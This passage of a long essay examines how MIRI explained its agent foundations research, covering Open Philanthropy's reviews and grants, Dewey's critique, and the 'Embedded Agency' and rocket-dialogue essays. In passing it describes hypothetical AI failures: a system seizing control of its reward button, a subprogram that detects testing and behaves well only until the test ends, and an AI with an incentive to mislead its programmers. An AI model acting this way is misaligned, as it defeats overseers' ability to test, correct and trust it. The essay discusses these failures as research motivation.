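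These advisers understood the motivation but weren't persuaded by it. One doubted that trusting its own reasoning would be a serious problem for a practical AI, because it could judge its reliability from experience, as people do. Soares agreed with most of that review and attributed the remaining disagreement to his beliefs about principled understanding and the influence of basic research. A better-written paper on theorem provers would be unlikely to have settled that disagreement.

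The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* raised an objection that also didn't depend on how well MIRI explained itself. A system can fail to notice a mathematical pattern and still be safe, as long as it is suitably unsure. A system can also be dangerous even if it meets the paper's definition, which allows it to be certain of something false today if it corrects itself eventually. The adviser preferred research like double Q-learning, which fixes a common learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good its options are. Soares agreed that such research was worthwhile, but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

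This adviser thought it "very possible" that they had misjudged the result. They found it more interesting to learn from the blog post that MIRI had two notions of good reasoning and was struggling to reconcile them. That problem led to logical induction, so a short informal post had conveyed what was promising about the work better than the paper did.

### The verdict and the grant

Open Philanthropy reported that the reviewers overall found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It compared everything it had reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would do substantially better. They generally didn't believe that solving the problems on MIRI's agenda would be crucial for reducing AI risk, though some thought it could help. They agreed strongly that the work was especially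 unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion about the work's relevance "particularly tentative".

The theorem-prover paper was the main exception. Its one external reviewer estimated that about twenty people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer called the paper "exceptionally well-written" and the results an important milestone, but noted that nobody had yet applied them to real software that updates itself.

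Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but decided against it mainly because it had reservations about the research. It thought there was a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. Several of its reasons for giving money had little to do with the papers. MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem early, it had inspired other useful people, and its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review. But Open Philanthropy worried that it might be wrong about the research, because so few people were clearly qualified to assess it.

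Christiano had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the alignment problem more deeply and see better how the work could help, which would fit the idea that the motivation takes years to absorb. But people are also more likely to spend years on a topic that seemed promising to them from the start, and Christiano had collaborated with MIRI. With only one such adviser, we can't tell these explanations apart. Christiano was also optimistic only relative to the other advisers, and the adviser who doubted that self-trust would be a practical problem cited his writing in support.

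### What Soares had predicted

Beckstead had asked Soares to predict the reviews in advance. The forecasts for the external reviewers can be set beside what happened:

| Paper | Forecast: bad / meh / good | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | One reviewer found the problem unexciting, and the other was "not extremely impressed" |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% / 57% / 8% | One found gaps in the proofs and only vague relevance, and the other thought it added very little |
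| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed, in unpublished reviews |
| Theorem-prover paper | 25% / 65% / 10% | The only external reviewer was impressed |

Soares was broadly right about the first two papers and clearly wrong about the last, the theorem-prover paper. He had expected most readers not to understand it and a few to dismiss it as an attempt at something Kurt Gödel had proved impossible, but the reviewer understood it well. The paper belonged to an established field whose experts already knew why the problem was hard, so they didn't need MIRI's view of AI to appreciate a solution.

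Soares also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect. The reviewer who found the gaps couldn't confirm that the main result was valid, but suspected the proof could be repaired. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

His comments on the forecasts are more informative than the percentages. He expected reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* to complain that it ignored obvious simplifications from online learning, and they did. He also expected that the advisers other than Christiano wouldn't feel they really understood why MIRI cared so much about logical uncertainty. The two published adviser reviews on that subject match his prediction, so he knew in advance which part of the motivation was missing from the papers.

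MIRI had told Open Philanthropy that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If poor reviews were likely either way, they are weak evidence that the research was poor. MIRI's correct prediction is no evidence that the research was good, because someone who privately thought the papers were mediocre could have predicted the same thing.

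Yudkowsky had suggested a different way to measure progress in an email that Open Philanthropy saw before the reviews and that Soares included with his comments. He thought most of the benefit came from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they were open. For example, someone might joke that it could be dangerous to hold an AI's off switch. It takes some conceptual progress to get from that joke to seeing that nobody knows how to make a capable AI indifferent to whether someone presses the switch. He expected the techniques that eventually make AI safe to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long. A reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." If one of MIRI's solutions looked hard, he took this as a sign that the researchers were still flailing around.

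By Yudkowsky's measure, it hardly matters that a student could derive *Asymptotic Convergence* in two days or that the difficult theorem-prover paper won praise. He may well be right that good ideas often look obvious afterwards, but trivial ideas look obvious too, and an outsider can't use his measure to tell them apart.

When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, its largest so far, it acknowledged that the reviews were "generally negative". Soares called the criticisms reasonable and said he either agreed with them or thought it would take a longer conversation to resolve the disagreement. He was more confident than the reviewers that the two papers on logical uncertainty were important steps, because they had led directly to logical induction. He suggested that if reviewers couldn't see this, MIRI might have explained itself badly, or the importance might be hard to judge "from the papers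 alone". Logical induction, which the external reviewers hadn't seen, was good evidence that the two papers had led to mathematical progress, but it didn't address the advisers' doubts about whether this line of research would make AI safer.

In his comments on the reviews, Soares said MIRI and Open Philanthropy had needed such long conversations partly because "inchoate mathematical intuitions" are hard to pass on. He hoped people could judge the intuitions more objectively once MIRI had a longer record of solving problems or failing to.

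### What a hundred hours of explanation produced

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), Dewey wrote that he had talked with MIRI many times about why it considered this research so important, and had often come away without clearly stated reasons. He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours writing down detailed arguments for it, including their conversations with MIRI and with each other. The detailed arguments didn't seem to capture MIRI's views very well, and neither Dewey nor other staff found them persuasive or easy to understand, so he used a simple argument instead.

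The argument for agent foundations research starts from two claims, that advanced AI will have an enormous effect on the world and that people won't be able to intervene once some systems become capable enough. Without a satisfying account of how such a system should reason and make decisions, we'll probably make many mistakes in designing it, and even minor ones are likely to give it catastrophically wrong goals. The conclusion is that we should understand what we're doing first, beginning with such an account. Dewey compared this to the basic science of Faraday, Maxwell and Turing, who pursued things that puzzled them and found truths that nobody could have predicted.

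This is a respectable argument, but it doesn't include logical uncertainty or any other particular topic on the agenda. You could accept every step and still study something else about how minds work. According to Dewey, MIRI knew of no other basic research that looked as valuable, but that is a further judgement, and the reasons for it aren't in the argument. After all those hours, Dewey had the same general motivation that one of the advisers had worked out from a single paper.

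He agreed with much of it, including most of MIRI's criticisms of existing theories, but he doubted that a better theory would apply to the systems people would build. He couldn't find a case where anyone had used a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict, explain or fix its problems. One might in principle describe a neural network as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but he didn't expect this to help anybody understand how the network works or might fail. He put the chance that HRAD would apply to early advanced AI at roughly 25%.

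He then considered how few AI researchers had become strong advocates of HRAD. Based on all these points, he estimated about a 20% chance that mature HRAD research would significantly help people build aligned AI if little other alignment research took place. He thought other approaches looked more promising, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that humans demonstrate or approve of, and that HRAD would add little if they succeeded. Taking this into account, he lowered his estimate to about 10%, the figure he considered relevant to decisions. He would have gone lower if he hadn't thought highly of MIRI's staff, who were much more optimistic.

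A 10% chance of significantly helping to prevent a catastrophe is a lot for a group of MIRI's size, and Dewey was keen to support at least some HRAD research. He thought MIRI was already about large enough to find out whether the work was more important than it looked. So someone could share his scepticism about the argument and still want MIRI to exist.

### Was communication the problem?

Dewey accepted that poor communication explained some of the lack of interest. MIRI was outside academia, and its researchers wrote about their work and motivation in an unusual way. But he didn't think this was the main explanation. The reviewers had generally described the papers' questions, conclusions and intended relation to AI risk thoughtfully and, as far as he could tell, accurately. They had also praised the theorem-prover paper, which he wouldn't have expected if they were dismissing MIRI for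 social reasons.

The published reviews only partly support Dewey's view, though he had read others that Open Philanthropy didn't publish. They describe the papers' questions and conclusions well, but one adviser gave no answer about how the papers relate to AI risk, and another was openly guessing. Dewey's experience is better evidence for his view, because he had received far more explanation than any of the reviewers and was still unconvinced.

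His most useful comparison was between HRAD and MIRI's other topics. Researchers at Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley had taken up value specification and the problem of building an AI that lets people correct it. MIRI had promoted these ideas too, from the same position outside academia, so its style and reputation can't fully explain why HRAD attracted so much less interest. This is about as close as the evidence comes to a control group, but the comparison is imperfect because it's easier to explain why an AI should let you switch it off than why it should have good probabilities for digits of pi.

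In the discussion under the essay, Dewey also said that Christiano's reasons for thinking his own approach to alignment promising were much easier to understand than MIRI's case for its research, even though Christiano was almost alone in arguing for his approach. Another commenter, who had followed MIRI since 2011 and heard many people defend its research from many angles, also felt they understood Christiano's approach better. Someone objected that Christiano's approach might only look simpler because fewer people had criticised it. That could be true, but it doesn't explain why readers found MIRI's original reasons hard to follow.

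Dewey also gave what he considered the best argument against his own position. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a very significant advance in philosophy, mainly because of conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated it. Yet few professional philosophers advocated it. He blamed this on social dynamics and poor communication, which could also explain AI researchers' response to HRAD. He replied that he knew of no comparable experts who had examined HRAD closely as a contribution to AI and come away impressed. The example is still awkward for him because decision theory is on his own list of HRAD topics, so he judged at least one part of the programme to be much better than its reception suggested.

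Commenters also questioned the choice of judges. One pointed out that all four advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to alignment based on it, so they might share a blind spot. The commenter named several people outside MIRI who knew its research well, including Abram Demski, who had since joined MIRI. Another commenter replied that probably nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning. Both points seem fair. Reviewers chosen for their familiarity with MIRI's work would mostly have been people who already liked it, so their reviews would have been a poor test of whether the papers could persuade anyone else.

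### Soares's reply to Dewey

Soares replied in the same discussion that Dewey's simple case was "a decent summary" of why MIRI prioritised this research, but he corrected two things. The first was the claim that minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic. He had in mind early design choices that seem small but later make a system extremely hard to align. The designers of the programming language C made a similar choice in the early 1970s, when they marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. This is still a major source of security flaws. Soares didn't think advanced AI had to be free of bugs, and he expected that a serious flaw would most often just stop the system from working.

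In his second correction, Soares said he would have put less emphasis on unknown dangers, which Dewey had made central to the argument. He wrote that MIRI often thought about kinds of failure that were easy to foresee, and chose basic problems whose solutions should help with many of them. It studied logical uncertainty because any AI that reasons realistically about the physical world will face it, and because people need to understand that reasoning to make sure the AI is working towards the right goals.

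Dewey asked for an example or two of a foreseeable kind of failure that some HRAD topic addressed. He was confused because MIRI seemed to have chosen logical uncertainty without any particular failure in mind. The answer from MIRI's side listed several failures, such as an AI with an incentive to mislead its programmers, or one whose goal matches theirs only while the AI is fairly weak. But it added that open problems usually didn't correspond to failures in a simple way. MIRI expected its research to help "in a gestalt way" with many failures at once. Dewey said he would think about it more.

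Surprisingly, this question was still open after so much discussion. The answer makes sense, because probability theory is useful for thousands of things and nobody developed it to prevent one particular accident. But to accept the answer, the listener also has to trust a researcher's sense of which theories will prove similarly useful, and Soares had found this kind of intuition hard to pass on.

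### The favourable review of 2017

Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a new grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It had renewed and increased its support sooner than expected, largely because a machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very positively. The reviewer was much like the expert Dewey had been missing, being interested in AI safety and generally regarded as outstanding by the machine learning community. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work.

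Open Philanthropy had another reason besides the review. It had by then made several more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI. On balance, its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical about the value of the research, but it now saw a much more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

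The episode supports Soares's claim that the two earlier papers had led to something better, and it weakens Dewey's argument from the lack of advocates. It is less clear what the episode implies about the reasons for doing MIRI's research, because Open Philanthropy presented the review mainly as an answer to its earlier difficulty in judging the research's technical quality. Open Philanthropy didn't name the researcher or say whether they had talked with the people who wrote the paper as well as reading it.

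## The informal essays of 2018 that set out the problems

In October 2018 MIRI published two informal works that cover much of what its papers leave out. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "The Rocket Alignment Problem" is a comic dialogue about why anyone would do this kind of research. "Embedded Agency", by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, is an illustrated survey of the open problems. It began as a series of posts, the first titled *Embedded Agents*, and became a paper the next year (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019). When MIRI asked for donations in late 2018, it recommended "Embedded Agency" to people who wanted to know what kind of work it did.

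### Alexei and Emmy

The survey begins with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, and he interacts with it only by pressing buttons and watching the screen. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no controller, and she can't hold the whole world in her head. She can study and improve herself, but she is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so her parts can break or work against her.

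Marcus Hutter's AIXI already provides a theory of Alexei. It extends Solomonoff's ideal predictor to an agent that also acts and receives rewards. AIXI considers every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Because AIXI isn't computable, none of those environments can contain it. Demski and Garrabrant write that AIXI makes them feel they really understand how Alexei works.

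In "Embedded Agency", Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant want to understand Emmy, an agent who is part of her environment, as well as they understand Alexei, who acts on his from outside. They divide what is missing into four areas. Decision theory is about how Emmy can choose an action when her choice is just another fact about the world. Embedded world-models are about how she can represent a world bigger than she is. Robust delegation is about how she can rely on a smarter successor, such as a machine she builds or her future self. Subsystem alignment is about keeping her parts from working against her.

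### Why an agent might take $5 instead of $10

Demski and Garrabrant's main example from decision theory is the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should obviously take the $10, but a reasonable-looking program can end up taking the $5.

The example uses two short programs, an agent and a universe. The universe outputs 5 if the agent outputs 5, and 10 if the agent outputs 10. The agent has the source code of both programs. It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent outputs 5, the universe outputs x, and if the agent outputs 10, the universe outputs y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10. You would expect it to find no such proof and output 10.

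Two facts about logic make this difficult. The first is that in formal logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false, as in "If Paris is in Japan, then 2 + 2 = 5". The second is Löb's theorem, which also made the two programs cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S.

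Let S be the sentence of this form in which x is 5 and y is 0. S is then the claim that the agent receives 5 if it takes the $5 and nothing if it takes the $10.

1. Suppose S is provable. The agent, given enough time, finds the proof. Since 5 is more than 0, it outputs 5.
2. The universe then outputs 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent doesn't output 10, so the second half of S is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
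4. So if S is provable, S is true. This argument uses only the source code, so the formal system can go through it too, and it proves "if S is provable, then S is true".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves S.
6. The agent finds this proof and takes the $5.

Strictly, "provable" has to mean provable within the agent's time limit, but the argument still works if the limit is long enough.

The agent makes no logical error. S is true because the agent never takes the $10, and anything follows from the false assumption that it does, including that it gets nothing. The agent turns down the $10 because it can prove that taking it pays nothing, and it can prove this only because it turns down the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious, and thinking for longer doesn't help the agent avoid it.

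In the comments on *Decision Theory* (2018), the post in the series that contains this argument, one reader said that the step from Löb's theorem to the example was harder to follow than anything else there. Another asked why the same argument doesn't prove that the $5 is worthless. Demski replied that the code treats the two bills differently, since the agent looks first for a proof in favour of the $5. If it looked first for a proof in favour of the $10, it would take the $10 by the same argument. You could instead write an agent that searches for proofs in favour of either bill, shortest first, and acts on the first one it finds. This agent takes the $10, because the real payoffs are easy to prove. But if you rewrite the universe's code so that it pays the same amounts and is harder to analyse, the shortest proof may be spurious.

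A later post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, challenges the first step. If an agent stops at the first relevant proof, it can't be sure that it won't find a proof in favour of the $10 before it reaches S. If it ignores all such proofs, its programmer has rigged it, and the result isn't very interesting. The published agent does ignore them, so the original argument is valid, but the second complaint applies. Demski's best answer to that complaint came in a reply to another commenter, where he said that somebody had once seriously proposed an agent like this, and that anyone who didn't know about spurious proofs could write one by accident.

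Another objection is that the example only shows how brittle logic-based systems are, which is why AI researchers have mostly abandoned them. Similarly, a commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* blames the attempt to use the "if" of formal logic to express the everyday "if", as in "if I took the $10, I would be richer".

Demski and Garrabrant argue that the same problem arises when an agent uses probabilities instead of logic. If the agent is certain it won't take the $10, it gives that action probability 0, so calculating the expected payoff of taking it means dividing zero by zero. With a little uncertainty the agent can do the calculation, but the answer may still not make sense. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path, and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects going right to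 end badly because it would be damaged, which is a bad reason to go left.

You could also make the agent occasionally try each action at random and learn from the results. That works in many cases, but Demski and Garrabrant describe one where it doesn't. An agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can predict how applicants normally behave. The interviewer can't predict a random theft, so the agent still gets the job and learns that stealing is profitable. If it then adopts stealing as a policy, the interviewer will predict the thefts and reject the agent.

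The agent needs the everyday "if", but nobody has written down how it works for an agent that can reason about its own code. One reader asked why people have no trouble taking the $10. Demski answered that you might well believe something absurd about the $5, such as that you would have to be blind to take it. This belief does no harm, because you take the $10 anyway. A formal agent can have an equally absurd belief about the better option and take the worse one because of it.

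### A coin, a button and a patient program

The central difficulty with embedded world-models is that an agent much smaller than its world may have no hypothesis that is exactly right. Demski and Garrabrant note that a Bayesian agent's beliefs can then swing back and forth forever. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent only ever considers two hypotheses, that it lands heads two-thirds of the time and that it lands heads one-third of the time. The agent starts with even odds. Each head doubles the odds of the first hypothesis, and each tail halves them. At some point heads will be ten ahead, and the agent will favour the first hypothesis by 1,024 to 1. Later tails will be ten ahead, and it will favour the second by the same odds, and these swings will never stop.

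You could fix this by adding a third hypothesis, but you can't add an exact description of the whole world. Beliefs about mathematics have the same problem. No computer can produce coherent probabilities, so an agent has to start with incoherent ones, and these can also swing back and forth if the agent updates them on each new proof. Demski and Garrabrant describe logical induction as an early attempt to do better.

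An example of the robust delegation problem is an AI system that gets a reward whenever its programmers press a button. They press it when they like what the system does, hoping that the system will work out what they want. But a clever enough system can get more reward by taking control of the button. The programmers could put the button inside a box that defends itself, but the system would still have a reason to break in.

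Dewey had suggested a solution in 2011, years before he assessed MIRI's research. The system would predict the outcome of each plan and judge it by the box's current standards, so a plan to tamper with the box would score poorly. Demski and Garrabrant find it striking that this removes the problem after many other strategies fail. But someone still has to specify those standards. If the system learns them from people, it might give everyone a drug that makes them want only the drug, because that preference is easy to satisfy.

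The danger in subsystem alignment comes from searching for a solution you don't know how to design. If the search is powerful enough, the program it finds may pursue a goal slightly different from the one you intended. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who want many other things. Such a program might detect that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over.

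The essays use a simplified case to show why testing isn't enough. Suppose you want a program that only prints 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. You can't understand the code, so you watch it run. Some programs print 1 for a very long time before printing a 0, so to be certain, you have to watch for as long as any program of that length can take to print its first 0. As programs get longer, that maximum time grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so any testing schedule you work out in advance will be too short for some program.

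### A puzzle, with the argument about risk left out

Demski and Garrabrant say they study agents that know their own actions because these agents reveal a confusion about what it means for an action to have consequences, even when everything about the world is known. They don't expect a future machine to pick up the wrong banknote. In their conclusion they generalise this, saying that in most cases they don't try to link a research problem directly to a particular failure. They aren't imagining AI systems that are written in formal logic or that cause disasters by being "bad at counterfactuals".

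Demski and Garrabrant have a broader reason for working on these problems. The usual concepts of agency don't carry over from Alexei to Emmy, so they are probably the wrong concepts. AI developers who still rely on them while building very capable systems will be in a bad position, and Demski and Garrabrant doubt that ordinary AI research will clear up the confusion. They hope a better understanding will help developers analyse their systems and predict how those systems will behave, with less need for blind search that might produce a program with its own goals.

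Demski and Garrabrant then say that the arguments about whether AI needs these insights are fairly long, and that they haven't tried to go into them. The closing post of the original series, MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), also describes the research as "an intellectual puzzle, and not as an instrumental strategy". Most of the problems come from the 2014 agenda, which presented them as useful to understand for aligning AI, whereas Demski and Garrabrant present them as parts of one mystery about how the universe works.

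They defend this choice on practical grounds. Someone who badly wants a result is tempted to rely on doubtful premises, while a curious person goes back and checks them. This seems like good advice for a researcher who has already decided to work on the problems. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to start, because most confusing things have nothing to do with AI safety.

A reader of *Embedded Agents* asked how much of the alignment problem embedded agency covers and what the other main parts are. Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations team, gave what he called an incomplete answer. He wrote of the other main parts, "That is what I am trying to figure out." He compared agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering, where people start from a plan, see what is wrong with it and fix it. His team was building up understanding until the problem looked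 easier, so he thought its work was more likely to help if advanced AI was a long way off. He wanted to avoid discussing how much of each approach the field needs, because people might take his justification of his own research as an official statement.

His caution is understandable, but it meant that a reader who publicly asked him for the motivation got only part of it, even though he was the person best placed to explain it.

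### The rocket dialogue

Yudkowsky's dialogue, which MIRI also posted on its website, deals with the mistake of trying to link each problem directly to a failure. It is set in a world with aeroplanes and good cannons but no calculus or Newtonian physics. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon won't get there, and that nobody knows where to point it instead. Alfonso, a sceptic, thinks of rockets as high-flying planes and assumes that the pilot will steer.

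Beth's institute studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that no real spaceplane will be fired from a cannon. Beth agrees, but she studies the question because anyone able to land a rocket on the Moon would find it easy, and she is alarmed that nobody can answer it. She uses cannons because people already have good mathematics for them. Her colleagues are also working on "logical undiscreteness", the problem of getting from a changing acceleration to a position. The reader can see that they are trying to invent calculus, but Alfonso can't imagine a pilot getting into trouble for adding up tiny arrows too slowly.

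The cannonball represents MIRI's work on agents that can trust their successors, logical undiscreteness represents logical uncertainty, and the cannon represents formal logic. Beth knows that mathematics can't guarantee a safe landing, but she wants it because two people with a precise model can find out which of them is mistaken. When she tells people why a rocket with some complicated design would miss the Moon, they answer, "Oh, my rocket won't do that," and if the design is vague enough, nobody can prove them wrong.

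This worked very well for some readers. One commenter on LessWrong, the forum that hosts much of the discussion of MIRI's research, wrote that the dialogue helped them properly understand that MIRI studied these problems as signs of confusion and wasn't predicting specific failures. Another said that MIRI had explained this before, in comments deep in old threads. The first commenter agreed, and quoted the answer Dewey got in 2017 when he asked which failures the research would prevent. They had probably read that answer at the time, but hadn't understood from it what the research was for.

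Other readers had the opposite reaction. One who was just learning about MIRI's research became less convinced of its value, because they expected AI researchers to be much more competent than the dialogue's spaceplane engineers. This reader found an earlier post by Jessica Taylor far clearer. Another found Beth's evasive answers very annoying, and hadn't realised that calculus didn't exist in her world.

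The main objection is that the analogy assumes what is in dispute. Every reader knows that Newton's mechanics exists and that you need it to reach the Moon, so Beth is obviously right and Alfonso is obviously wrong. Nobody knows whether there is an equally useful theory of agency, and some critics doubt that rationality has a precise theory at all. In a similar dialogue about steam engines, a theorist could tell Thomas Newcomen in 1712 that he should understand heat first, but his engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before anyone worked out thermodynamics.

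Defenders of the dialogue replied in the comments that it only describes the kind of work MIRI thinks is necessary and isn't meant to prove MIRI right. That is a fair defence, and Beth admits in the dialogue that the cannonball problem may turn out not to matter. But it means that a reader who understands the dialogue perfectly still has no new reason to believe its premises.

A commenter who liked MIRI but was sceptical of its approach pointed out two ways in which the analogy fails. First, rocket engineers can launch a few rockets, watch them miss and learn from it. The usual reply about AI is that the first serious failure might kill everyone, but nothing in Beth's world corresponds to that. Beth does suggest that steering fins may stop working at great heights, so that a pilot couldn't correct a bad course, but she puts off explaining why. Second, someone who understands orbits knows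 how to use that knowledge, because she can choose the rocket's direction and speed. It is less clear what the designers of a superhuman AI would adjust, even with a good theory of how it makes decisions. Its behaviour would also depend on its goals, and on a world that it sees better than they do.

### From the puzzles to the danger

A careful reader of these two works will understand the puzzles much better than a reader of the papers alone, and will also learn something about risk. The button and the patient program both show how an AI system could escape its makers' control, and neither needs further explanation. But these examples belong to robust delegation and subsystem alignment. The links from decision theory and world-models to risk are longer, and the reader has to put them together from different parts of the survey.

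One of these links starts from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people aim for it. Suppose you want the best of many options. Their true values are mostly within 2 or 3 of zero, but your measurement of each is off by exactly 10, up or down with equal chance. If you pick the option with the highest measurement, you will almost certainly get one that scored 10 too high. Someone who knows how the errors work can do much better. They can tell that an option measuring 12 must be worth 2, because 22 is practically impossible, and that one measuring −7 must be worth 3, so they pick the second.

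Demski and Garrabrant point out that this Bayesian correction can be trusted only if the agent's hypotheses include the truth, and an embedded agent can't count on that. This limitation is a good reason to care about embedded world-models, because it means that an AI system searching a huge number of plans for the one that seems best by human standards may pick one that exploits a flaw in its model of those standards.

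It doesn't follow that a theory of embedded world-models is the way to prevent the problem. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a partial remedy called quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. The system picks at random from the best 1% of a range of actions that people already trust on average. Even if all the errors fall in that 1%, the expected error is at most a hundred times the average. This calculation requires no theory of embedded agency. Demski and Garrabrant have doubts about the remedy because somebody has to supply the trusted range, and because a system that improved itself would have no particular reason to keep the rule. The second doubt does lead back to their own research, on how an agent can trust its successors.

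The survey shows that the puzzles are related to real dangers. It gives much less reason to think that solving them in theory would make the systems people build safer, which Dewey had doubted in 2017. Demski and Garrabrant say that treating an agent as separate from its world becomes a worse approximation as AI gets smarter, but they don't argue for this at any length.

LessWrong's users voted *Embedded Agents* the best post of 2018 and the rocket dialogue the second best, according to *2018 review voting results*. One commenter on *Embedded Agents* said that the series was the first time they felt they understood MIRI's research. But LessWrong's users were an unusually sympathetic audience, and feeling that you understand a research programme doesn't mean you can defend it. The *2018 AI Safety Literature Review*, which followed MIRI's output for donors, still said that the work required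 "a considerable belief in their long-term vision" and was hard to judge independently. The University of Cambridge's announcement for a talk, *Embedded Agency*, listed the series as the reading and said that the theory might help solve two safety problems, self-modification and agents that seize control of their own reward. It added that other people thought the theory wasn't so important.

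## Conversation, workshops and hiring as channels

Most of the people already doing this research when "Embedded Agency" came out had learned the reasons for it from the papers, an online forum and each other. Nate Soares wrote in his 2018 update that many people who end up convinced by MIRI at first find it weird or silly, and change their minds after "some months or years of MIRI's worldview slowly rubbing off on them". He recommended some books, some workshops, "or just hanging out with folks in or near MIRI" to readers who thought this might happen to them.

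MIRI gave people many chances to do so. The figures below come from its *2015 in review* (2016), its reviews of 2016 and 2018, its 2019 fundraising post, and the participant lists in its *Research Workshops*.

| Channel | Scale | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Foundations Forum | 139 posts by MIRI researchers and collaborators in 2015 | Several results that hadn't become papers |
| MIRIx groups | 36 events in 2015, "dozens" in 2016 | No figures |
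| Summer research workshops | Six in 2015, with 40 guests | Two job offers, together with that year's Summer Fellows Program |
| Summer Fellows Program | 20 places for 50 applicants in 2017, 30 places for over 170 in 2018 | New collaborations, no hiring figures |
| AI Risk for Computer Scientists | Eight workshops in 2018, eight in 2019 | From 2018: one hire, four interns, about ten good prospects |
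| Internships | Nine interns in 2018, for about two and a half months each | Formal job offers to two |

### Mailing lists, a forum and local groups

Mailing lists were the first channel. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that a draft was announced on the SL4 mailing list in April 2002. In 2015 MIRI started a mailing list for its technical results and launched the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, where researchers could discuss unfinished work in public.

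The forum suited people who already knew the subject. At a workshop in May 2015, Scott Garrabrant proposed an informal conjecture that linked counterfactuals to the lengths of proofs. Sam Eisenstat, another guest, later showed that both the conjecture and a revised version were false. Neither of them worked for MIRI at the time. A newcomer would have found it hard to join in, as posts from that year had titles like "Waterfall Truth Predicates" and "A Simple Model of the Löbstacle", a pun on the obstacle that Löb's theorem creates for an agent that wants to trust its successors.

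The local groups began outside MIRI. Garrabrant and a few others wanted to hold their own versions of MIRI's workshops and gave them a name with "MIRI" in it. MIRI worried that people would think it was running them, so it suggested "MIRIx", after the independent TEDx events. MIRI (2014) offered to pay for such workshops, which could be as simple as friends reading MIRI papers together with snacks and whiteboards. Sometimes a MIRI researcher would attend or call in to the first meeting to give tutorials and answer questions. Groups without this help had to rely mainly on the papers, which contain little about why the problems matter.

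MIRI says it funded the programme to get more people thinking about AI safety, to find researchers to invite to its main workshops, and to find researchers to hire. It ended the programme in 2024.

### The research workshops

Each of the six workshops in the summer of 2015 lasted three days and dealt with one topic from the 2014 agenda. Five to seven guests joined the same four people from MIRI each time: Yudkowsky, Soares, Benya Fallenstein and Patrick LaVictoire. The group discussed open problems and then started projects. One project led to a forum post called "What's logical coherence for anyway?", so at least one participant seems to have still been thinking about the motivation afterwards.

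Some guests went on to work with MIRI. Ben Levinstein, then at Oxford, wrote a decision theory paper with Soares that *The Journal of Philosophy* accepted. Jan Leike, who had also come to an earlier workshop, wrote a game theory paper with Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor. Garrabrant, Eisenstat and Abram Demski later joined the research staff, and Vanessa Kosoy became a paid research associate. MIRI's reviews don't record what the other guests thought of the case for the research.

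Daniel Dewey spent a week at a MIRI workshop in Oxford in November 2013. He also joined Paul Christiano, Nick Beckstead and Owen Cotton-Barratt at a MIRIx workshop on the technical agenda, hosted by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford. Dewey was still sceptical in 2017, after many more conversations during Open Philanthropy's review. Christiano attended three workshops of a week or more in 2013 and 2014, the last of which was only for people who had been to earlier ones, and then developed a different approach to alignment. Both had far more access to MIRI's researchers than a newcomer could hope for. Talking to those researchers may be necessary for understanding the motivation, but it isn't enough to make someone accept it.

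MIRI continued to hold events for people it knew well. MIRI's *September 2016 Newsletter* (2016) reports a "veterans' workshop" on decision theory for staff and long-time collaborators, and veterans also made up most of the thirteen people at a workshop that November. This must have saved a lot of explaining, but it also meant that fewer people were likely to ask why the problem was worth working on.

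### Summer fellows and computer scientists

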